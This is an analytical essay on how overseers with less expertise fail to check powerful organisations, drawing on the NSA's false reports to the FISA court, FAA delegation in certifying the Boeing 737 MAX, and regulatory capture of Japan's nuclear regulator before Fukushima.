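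A report could be false even though everyone who contributed to it was honest. An engineer who knew how the alert list worked might not know what the lawyers had promised the court, and the lawyers might misunderstand the list. NSA's review similarly blamed a lack of shared understanding among its operational, technical, legal and oversight staff. Before January 2009, its oversight office had not audited a particular database of call records because it did not know that the database was part of the system. When an NSA lawyer circulated the draft of the first report in 2006, he asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", which suggests that he was not trying to mislead the court.

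Walton was less forgiving, writing that the "archived data" reading "strains credulity" because the NSA decided when and where to archive the records and could have escaped the rule whenever it liked. The NSA's general counsel's office had also allowed the use of unapproved numbers on the alert list, yet a lawyer in that office drafted the report saying the numbers met the standard. Colleagues who knew the programme saw the draft and did not correct it. Almost all the evidence for an innocent explanation comes from the NSA, and Walton did not rule on whether anyone had lied.

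The court's documents do not show that any official knowingly deceived it, so the more likely explanation seems to be ignorance, together with carelessness about a description that suited the agency. The CIA, by contrast, had refused to give the Senate committee documents it asked for. The difference affects which remedies can work. The threat of punishment may stop an expert from lying, but it can at most give a witness who sincerely believes a false report a reason to check more carefully.

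The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could not detect either problem by itself because it saw the programme only through the government's reports, and it acknowledged that it "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". A false statement in those reports would have looked the same whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. No opposing lawyer questioned the NSA's witness, and the judges had no engineers to inspect the system. The people whose records the NSA searched could not complain because they did not know about the searches. By March 2009 Walton had concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was obeying the rules.

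A very simple police patrol might still have exposed the alert list. A judge who picked one number from it at random in January 2009 and asked for the grounds for suspicion would have had an 89% chance of picking one that had not met the standard. The judge would have needed access to the real list but no technical knowledge. The same check would not have revealed the second tool, which the NSA's own staff found only when they examined the whole system.

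### Outside advisers and the privacy board

In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records and provided for outside advisers to the court, known as amici curiae ("friends of the court"). The court can call on these advisers, mostly lawyers with security clearances, when a case raises a new or significant legal question. Since 2024 they have also commented on the government's annual applications under Section 702 of the surveillance act.

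Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The court instead approved the agencies' general procedures once a year. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The agencies also collect targets' messages to Americans, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

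The advisers have had some effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a blog post that favours renewing the law, reports that one of them alerted the court that the government's use of Section 702 data to vet foreign travellers could expose the identities of Americans in contact with them. The court then restricted what the NSA could pass on. An adviser can therefore supply some of the argument that a one-sided hearing lacks. But an adviser who read the NSA's report in 2006 would have seen the same false description as the judge.

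The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with up to five members, is better placed to investigate facts because it can read classified documents and question officials. Its review of the telephone programme showed how useful this access could be. In 2009 the government had defended the programme by citing 275 reports to the FBI, which had led to three preliminary investigations. Walton asked for better evidence. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

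In 2025, however, the board lost all but one of its members, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported. President Donald Trump had fired members without cause. A federal district court ruled the firings unlawful and ordered reinstatement, but the government appealed, according to the Cato Institute (2026). In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) was still expressing concern about the case in November 2026.

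In April 2026, with one member left, the board issued a staff report on Section 702. According to PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, the board's own summary, the report concluded that the programme remained one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats and that recent reforms were helping to protect privacy. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the staff found that the agencies followed the rules on choosing targets more than 99% of the time, and that the FBI followed its newest rules on searching for Americans 98.5% of the time. Those searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and the staff worried that the reforms might be discouraging agents from making proper searches.

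Critics questioned the report's independence and its content. The Cato Institute called it a solo publication by the board's only remaining member, Beth Williams. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained that the report left out a secret interpretation of Section 702 that the board had covered in a classified annex in 2023. He also said that the FBI had refused to explain why "sensitive" searches, which include those about journalists and political or religious organisations, had more than tripled in a year.

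High compliance rates are reassuring only if the agencies record every search. According to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, argues that these searches were left out of audits and the annual count because the agencies had not logged them as searches. The board's staff reported that the FBI now records its use of such a filter. In the 2009 episode, the NSA's overseers had concentrated on analysts' access to the records and also missed some searches, which ran automatically.

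### Laws that expire

Unlike a permanent power, one with an expiry date ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. The agency therefore has to make its case again, and legislators can demand concessions even if they don't understand the system. In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)*. FBI staff now receive yearly training on the rules, and each week the Justice Department audits the bureau's searches for Americans.

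In 2026 Congress could not agree on the next renewal of Section 702. The House passed one in April by 235 to 191, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House then rejected even a three-week extension by 218 to 198, according to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an unsigned newsletter. House Democrats refused to support any extension unless Trump reversed his choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, objecting that the bill did not require a warrant for searches about Americans. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

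The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that two Republican committee chairmen had warned before the lapse of a "potential significant gap in foreign intelligence collection". But the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, so the March 2026 approval allows collection until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies' legal protections also continue and that the court can still compel them to comply. Defense One (2026) reported some doubt about whether agencies could add new targets. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies refused to cooperate.

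Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December 2026. Supporters hoped to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Adding it would weaken the expiry date as a tool of oversight, because members who wanted to insist on a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, urged Congress to act before his party took control in January, and predicted a "very different" law if it waited. Wyden wanted major reforms first, and said he had never felt so close to achieving them, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

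An expiry date therefore gives the legislature mostly bargaining power, which depends on its willingness to let the programme end. Legislators who fear an attack if it stops, and who rely on the agencies to tell them how likely that is, may accept almost any terms. A deadline also doesn't help them work out what to ask for. The 2026 lapse owed much to a dispute over an appointment, which members could judge without knowing anything about search filters. The telephone-records order expired about every 90 days, but the court kept renewing it because the reports repeated a false description that gave it no reason to stop. More frequent deadlines would not have corrected that description.

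A power may not end completely when it expires, either. The business-records provision that the court had used to approve the telephone programme lapsed in 2020. Wyden says the government has since used a loophole to more than quadruple its warrantless collection under the expired authorities.

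## The US aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

The surveillance court relied on the NSA to report its own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly in the US, relies even more heavily on the firms it regulates. It lets employees of manufacturers such as Boeing check much of their employer's work and approve it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software that the FAA had not properly understood played a critical part in both crashes.

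### How delegated certification works

Federal law lets the FAA have qualified private persons carry out the examinations, tests and inspections needed for a certificate. At Boeing, the FAA delegates this work to a unit of Boeing employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they check a design against its rules. The unit's lead administrator was also a Boeing vice president.

After the crashes, the FAA set up a panel of its own staff and members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), shows how hard it was for these representatives to reach the regulator. A representative who had difficulty with a question first had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit. Representatives could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand the FAA's documented methods, and then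 had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, some of them new to the work. The engineers had to audit the unit and approve whatever the FAA had not delegated, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

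These numbers are part of the case for delegation. To match the size of Boeing's unit, the FAA office would need about 33 times as many people as it has, and they would still have to learn about each new design from Boeing. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to expertise they don't have. The safety record is also very good. When the panel reported, there had been one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one airline passenger death in the US in more than ten years.

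That record shows that flying can be very safe when the regulator delegates, but it can't show how much delegation is safe. Delegation on the 737 MAX also went beyond normal practice. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later delegated others it had meant to keep. The panel did not think that delegating the acceptance of these plans was common at other manufacturers.

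### How the software's authority grew

The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

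Boeing originally intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told congressional investigators he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice. As at the NSA, people inside the organisation did not fully understand the system they were responsible for.

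Boeing's safety analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which dealt only with high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D but did not redo the analysis, because its engineers had judged high speed to be the critical case and thought the old analysis was enough. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

Boeing used similar reasoning about the sensors. It had already rated the failure of one sensor combined with false readings from the other as catastrophic, and considered it extremely improbable, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It also did not examine lesser failures, on the grounds that it had covered the worst case. But MCAS had made one of those lesser failures, a false reading from a single sensor, far more dangerous.

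Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. If a pilot responded within four seconds, the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. Boeing also assumed the pilot would return the stabiliser to its previous position each time, so several activations would be no worse than one.

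The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance, which allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. But this guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer. The FAA's guidance therefore helped make a poor assumption look acceptable.

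Boeing made another questionable assumption in its probability calculations. The rules required a "hazardous" MCAS failure to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, which allowed the system failure itself to have a probability as high as one in ten thousand. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it here was not standard practice.

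### What reached the FAA

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), lets readers compare what people inside Boeing knew with what they told the regulator.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA learned |
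|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed | The committee had no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
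| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS | FAA officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know of the redesign until after the first crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing told the FAA after the first crash |

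Boeing had a financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

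Boeing approved the redesign and, within hours, asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual. The committee could not establish whether anyone coordinated the two decisions. But with MCAS missing from the manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training without a simulator.

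Much of this silence was within the rules. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents recording the simulator result, and the committee accepted that not every failure by a representative broke FAA regulations or guidance.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. Boeing had briefed some FAA staff, although the panel could not find out what it had told them. Most of the paperwork consisted of revisions to documents for the previous 737, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. Boeing did not update several documents when it expanded the software, and the FAA received the hazard assessment too late to influence the design. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but later delegated that review to Boeing.

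The certification rules also made the danger hard to see. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the FAA examined what had changed and the areas those changes affected. The angle sensors had not changed, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review. But MCAS depended on them, and false readings triggered it in both crashes. The panel recommended that reviews also cover the areas "affecting a change".

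The panel and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* both found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for certifying a modified aircraft. A regulator that judges a manufacturer by whether it followed the process may therefore approve an unsafe aircraft, especially if the process was written for simpler ones.

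### Between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

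Within days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions that did not mention MCAS by name. The FAA had included it in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

By December, Boeing had told the FAA that nobody had tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS, and that the company had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA did not consider this a breach of its rules. It had also estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people.

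The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding them. It may have considered fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet a tolerable risk for the time a software fix would take. But it could have removed that risk by grounding the aircraft, at a large cost to Boeing and the airlines. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

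### Knowledge, staff or will

The official investigations agree that the FAA did not understand MCAS when it certified the aircraft, but emphasise different reasons. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General pointed to poor communication and guidance that did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

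The Joint Authorities Technical Review also blamed fragmented information, but gave more weight to staffing. It thought that a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some engineers knew little about key technical parts of the aircraft. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. For example, the FAA might have required a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

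The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing of concealment and the FAA of regulatory capture. It said FAA managers had overruled their own specialists to side with Boeing, for instance over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of the safety staff who responded did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report them.

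The committee's evidence on Boeing is strong because much of it comes from the company's own emails and minutes. The international panel had less opportunity to find such evidence because it worked for only about five months, mostly reviewed technical documents, and reported to the FAA's head of aviation safety, who had set it up. The committee's evidence that the FAA lacked the will to act is weaker for the original certification. The survey measures opinion across the agency's safety staff, the dispute over the 787 had nothing to do with MCAS, and officials who did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful could not have chosen to overlook it.

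The months between the crashes are better evidence of whether the FAA was willing to act, since by then it had its own estimate of the danger. Ignorance may still have played a part. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told the committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. He also did not know about the test pilot's ten-second response, although a widely reported hearing had made it public five weeks earlier.

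More staff would have helped only if they had received better information, since even a hundred more engineers reading the same outdated documents might have missed the redesign. The 24 engineers the FAA already had might have caught it if they had been given the right documents and time to study them.

### When delegation hides changes

Boeing's representatives had the expertise that delegation is supposed to provide. In 2015 one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false readings, the combination that later brought down both aircraft. Other Boeing employees, especially test pilots, discounted the 2016 concerns, which went no further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a direct and protected line to the FAA, which might have allowed the agency's engineers to judge the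 question themselves.

That would not always have been enough. The representative who agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS had no complaint to pass on, and neither did the one who agreed in 2017 to leave the faulty alert unrepaired until 2020. The FAA therefore also needed a way to find problems that Boeing's representatives did not consider problems or did not want to raise.

This depends largely on who decides what the regulator examines. Other aviation authorities have published criteria that typically require manufacturers to show them anything that is critical, is new or has caused problems before. The panel could not work out how Boeing and the FAA chose what the FAA's office would see. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it, but the panel thought the differences were important enough to make it new. If the regulator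 relies on the manufacturer's description to decide how closely to look, an honest misjudgement can hide a dangerous change as effectively as deliberate concealment.

Delegation is safer when the regulator sets these criteria itself and applies them again whenever the design changes. It can then leave most of the calculations to the manufacturer. Some of the checking would not require an engineer. Anyone who compared the safety analysis with the finished software could have seen that the analysis covered Revision C and the software was Revision E. As with a random check of the NSA's alert list, the overseer would have needed the real documents more than technical skill. An engineer would then have had to decide whether the difference mattered.

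The panel concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. It recommended that the FAA take a direct part in safety-critical work, hire enough experienced engineers and reject system descriptions scattered among several documents.

The FAA appointed an independent board of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing for the redesign of MCAS. The agency's routine oversight changed more slowly. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approved designs and was still short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. But the inspector general concluded that "much work remains", according to Gates's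 *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021).

The FAA must also check that Boeing builds each aircraft to the approved design. It had already missed one such failure on the MAX, when Boeing knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working sensor alert that the approved design required. By September 2020, the committee knew of no action the FAA had taken against the company. The inspector general later audited the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production. According to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, the inspector general found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems in Boeing's factories.

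## Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in north-eastern Japan. Seawater flooded the emergency generators, the cooling systems lost power and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people left their homes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it.

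An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012 that the nuclear industry had captured its regulator. The House committee later made the same accusation against the FAA over the 737 MAX. Both findings came after disasters, when a regulator's mistakes look obvious and it is tempting to blame them on close ties with industry.

### How an industry can capture its regulator

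In 1971 the American economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars. The firms therefore organise and offer politicians votes and money, while the customers hardly notice. His examples included state licences for occupations and weight limits on lorries, which helped the railways.

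The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model in 1991 in which a firm captures its regulator by getting it to hide information from Congress. Suppose a firm makes $10 million more if Congress believes that its costs are high. The regulator may find evidence of the true costs, and it can hide that evidence but not fake it. The firm would spend up to $10 million to keep the regulator quiet. Since it can't openly pay a bribe, it has to use indirect favours, such as a future job, and each $2 it spends might be worth only $1 to the regulator. Silence is then worth at most $5 million to the regulator, so Congress can get the evidence by offering a slightly larger reward. Congress can also make the firm's contract less generous, so that the firm gains less from secrecy.

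A regulator may also favour an industry without expecting anything in return. James Kwak, an American law professor, calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, look up to or often meet. Expertise asymmetry probably makes it more likely, because regulators who need the industry's engineers to explain a reactor may also adopt the engineers' view of which dangers are realistic.

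### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that the industry repeatedly and deliberately directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to disprove. They should then show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

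A bad decision that helps an industry doesn't meet this standard on its own. The regulator may have made a mistake, or a rule that serves the public may happen to benefit some firms. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so an investigator can nearly always find someone who gained.

A motive doesn't prove capture either. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a lawyer who later became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what Olney expected, and he may have had an interest in the matter.

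Stigler was mainly worried about firms that wanted more regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement, which is what the Diet's commission alleged. They also think capture is a matter of degree, and that a weakly captured regulator may still be much better than none.

Their standard will miss some real cases, because firms rarely write down that they intend to harm the public. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that the two editors doubt whether any case uncontroversially meets it. Industry influence isn't always harmful. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a model in which an official open to industry influence can be preferable if that influence improves the quality of regulation.

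### What the Diet's commission found

NISA, the regulator, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power in Japan and abroad. The ministry rotated its officials every two or three years, so few became experts on reactors. The Diet's Fukushima investigation commission (2012), in a Japanese digest of its findings, attributed regulatory capture partly to the way careers worked in government and industry. People joined straight from university, stayed for life and rose by seniority, and the commission found that they learned to follow precedent and protect their organisation.

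NISA therefore depended on the industry for technical knowledge. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cites Wang and Chen's finding that NISA lacked full-time technical experts to write comprehensive rules. The agency relied largely on retired or active engineers from nuclear companies. Retired officials also took jobs in industry, a practice known as *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), while industry experts moved into government and its advisory bodies.

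The commission gave several examples of weak or delayed rules. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate official body that wrote safety guidelines, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all mains and generator power. It told the operators they didn't need to, then asked them to write the justification. The guidelines assumed somebody would restore power within about 30 minutes, but at Fukushima it took days.

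In 2006 the authorities introduced stricter earthquake guidelines that also covered tsunamis, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009, but the company put it off until January 2016. Meanwhile, evidence of the danger from tsunamis was growing.

| Evidence of danger | When NISA knew | What NISA did |
|---|---|---|
| A tsunami that reached the plant's ground level could cut all power | 2006 | It gave TEPCO no specific instructions to fix the problem |
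| TEPCO's estimate, based on a ninth-century tsunami, of waves nearly nine metres high | 2009 | It did not order new defences |
| TEPCO's 2008 calculation of a possible tsunami of 15.7 metres | 7 March 2011 | The real tsunami arrived four days later |

The commission also found that the industry had fought stricter rules through its trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. TEPCO feared that new requirements would interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, since opponents could argue that the existing plants had been unsafe. According to a passage quoted by the National Research Council, TEPCO "manipulated the cozy relationship with the regulators to take the teeth out of regulations".

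### Testing the commission's verdict

Carpenter and Moss would first ask what the public interest required. One reasonable answer is that a plant should be able to keep its reactors cool after any flood that credible evidence suggests, if the precautions cost little compared with a meltdown. One could object that the evidence was too weak, since TEPCO based its 15.7-metre calculation on a 2002 government forecast that some engineers doubted. Japanese courts shared some of that doubt when they acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two of them in March 2025. But a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than a precaution does, and moving some generators uphill would have been cheap.

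There is also good evidence that policy favoured the industry. Operators did not have to prepare for a long blackout, and NISA accepted years of delay in addressing earthquake and tsunami risks.

The industry's intent is clearest in its lobbying against stricter rules. It is less clear in the blackout guideline, because the operators supplied a justification only after officials had made up their minds and asked for one. The officials may have been serving the industry, or they may have believed a long blackout was too unlikely to matter.

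The hardest part to establish is how much of the delay the industry caused. NISA's own ministry wanted nuclear power to expand, and the government had told the public for decades that it was safe, so officials had reasons of their own to avoid rules that implied otherwise. Some failures also happened without pressure from industry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American nuclear regulator required plants to prepare for disasters beyond those they were designed to withstand. The National Research Council notes that Japan's regulators did not tell the utilities about these requirements, even after the Americans published them. TEPCO didn't learn of them independently either, so it can't have lobbied against them.

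TEPCO kept the 15.7-metre calculation to itself for almost three years, so NISA's ignorance of it isn't good evidence of capture. Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a private inquiry, reports that later trials revealed that TEPCO's managers had put off tsunami measures. This strengthens the case that the company acted deliberately, but not the case that NISA did.

The commission showed that the industry tried to weaken the rules and got much of what it wanted. It did not separate the industry's influence from the government's own enthusiasm for nuclear power as clearly as Carpenter and Moss would require. It also wrote that a lack of expertise "resulted in" capture, but the two are separate problems. An official who can't check an engineer's argument may accept a bad one even if the engineer sincerely believes it. Replacing that official with someone more independent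 but no better informed might not change the decision.

### When regulators go to work for industry

*Amakudari* could lead to regulatory capture, because officials may go easy on firms that might later hire them. It could also make officials stricter, if firms want to hire people who have shown that they are good at their work.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested both possibilities at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged toughness by measures such as the damages collected and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. On average, lawyers who later left for private law firms got tougher outcomes. Those who joined firms that defend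 clients against the SEC, and those based in Washington, showed some signs of leniency.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials who leave for the private sector generally did it favours while in office. But they don't prove that the prospect of a job made the lawyers stricter, since the most able lawyers may both win more cases and get more offers.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found more cause for concern among patent examiners. Their 2018 paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, compared examiners' decisions on applications from firms that later hired them with the same examiners' other decisions and with their colleagues' decisions. Examiners' grant rates were about ten percentage points higher for their future employers. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents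 less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker ones.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used publicly posted CVs to study American bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict than when it was lax, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers suggest that complicated rules and tough enforcement make people who understand them more valuable to banks.

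The visibility of the work may explain these differences. A successful SEC lawsuit is public, so a lawyer can build a reputation by winning it. An examiner who approves one doubtful patent among hundreds attracts little attention, but the applicant benefits. Officials who drafted Japanese nuclear rules were in a position closer to the examiner's, because few outsiders could tell a strict technical rule from a weak one. Publishing such work and having independent experts review it might therefore do more good than banning officials from taking industry jobs. A ban could also make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology.

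### Supervisors who knew and did not act

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as technology companies deposited their money. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

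Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, published a review of its own failings. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. But they had noticed many of its weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

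Supervisors saw problems with how the bank managed interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a formal finding about it until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, and had begun work on an agreement that would have required it to fix other weaknesses, but the bank failed before they had finished either.

According to the review, supervisors spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus. Some staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. The review attributed this partly to a policy change under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed that explanation. An official reviewing his own institution may prefer to blame its earlier leadership, but the unfinished actions and the 31 open findings do not depend on his judgement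 about policy.

The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress in 2015 to exempt banks of its size from some of the stricter rules. Congress relaxed them in 2018. Becker was also a director of the regional Federal Reserve Bank whose staff supervised his bank, although such directors have no role in supervision. His lobbying shows that the industry sought weaker rules, but not that he influenced the supervisors' decisions about the bank or that Congress relaxed the rules against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency.

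More expertise would have helped the supervisors see how quickly customers might withdraw their money, but it would not have made them act on the problems they had already found. That required deadlines, automatic penalties for missing them, and managers who would support a supervisor who acted before the evidence was complete.

NISA did not know about the calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami, but it had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant. A better engineer at NISA might have worked out the height of the wave independently, but would still have needed superiors willing to order TEPCO to act on it.

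### The replacement regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), under the environment ministry. The NRA has more legal independence than NISA had, and the National Research Council reports that the NRA's senior officials may not move to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The government also limited the ability of NRA staff to take jobs in the industry. In 2014 the NRA absorbed a separate body of technical specialists, which roughly doubled its staff. It can apply new safety rules to existing reactors, so an old plant can't keep running simply because it met the rules when it was built.

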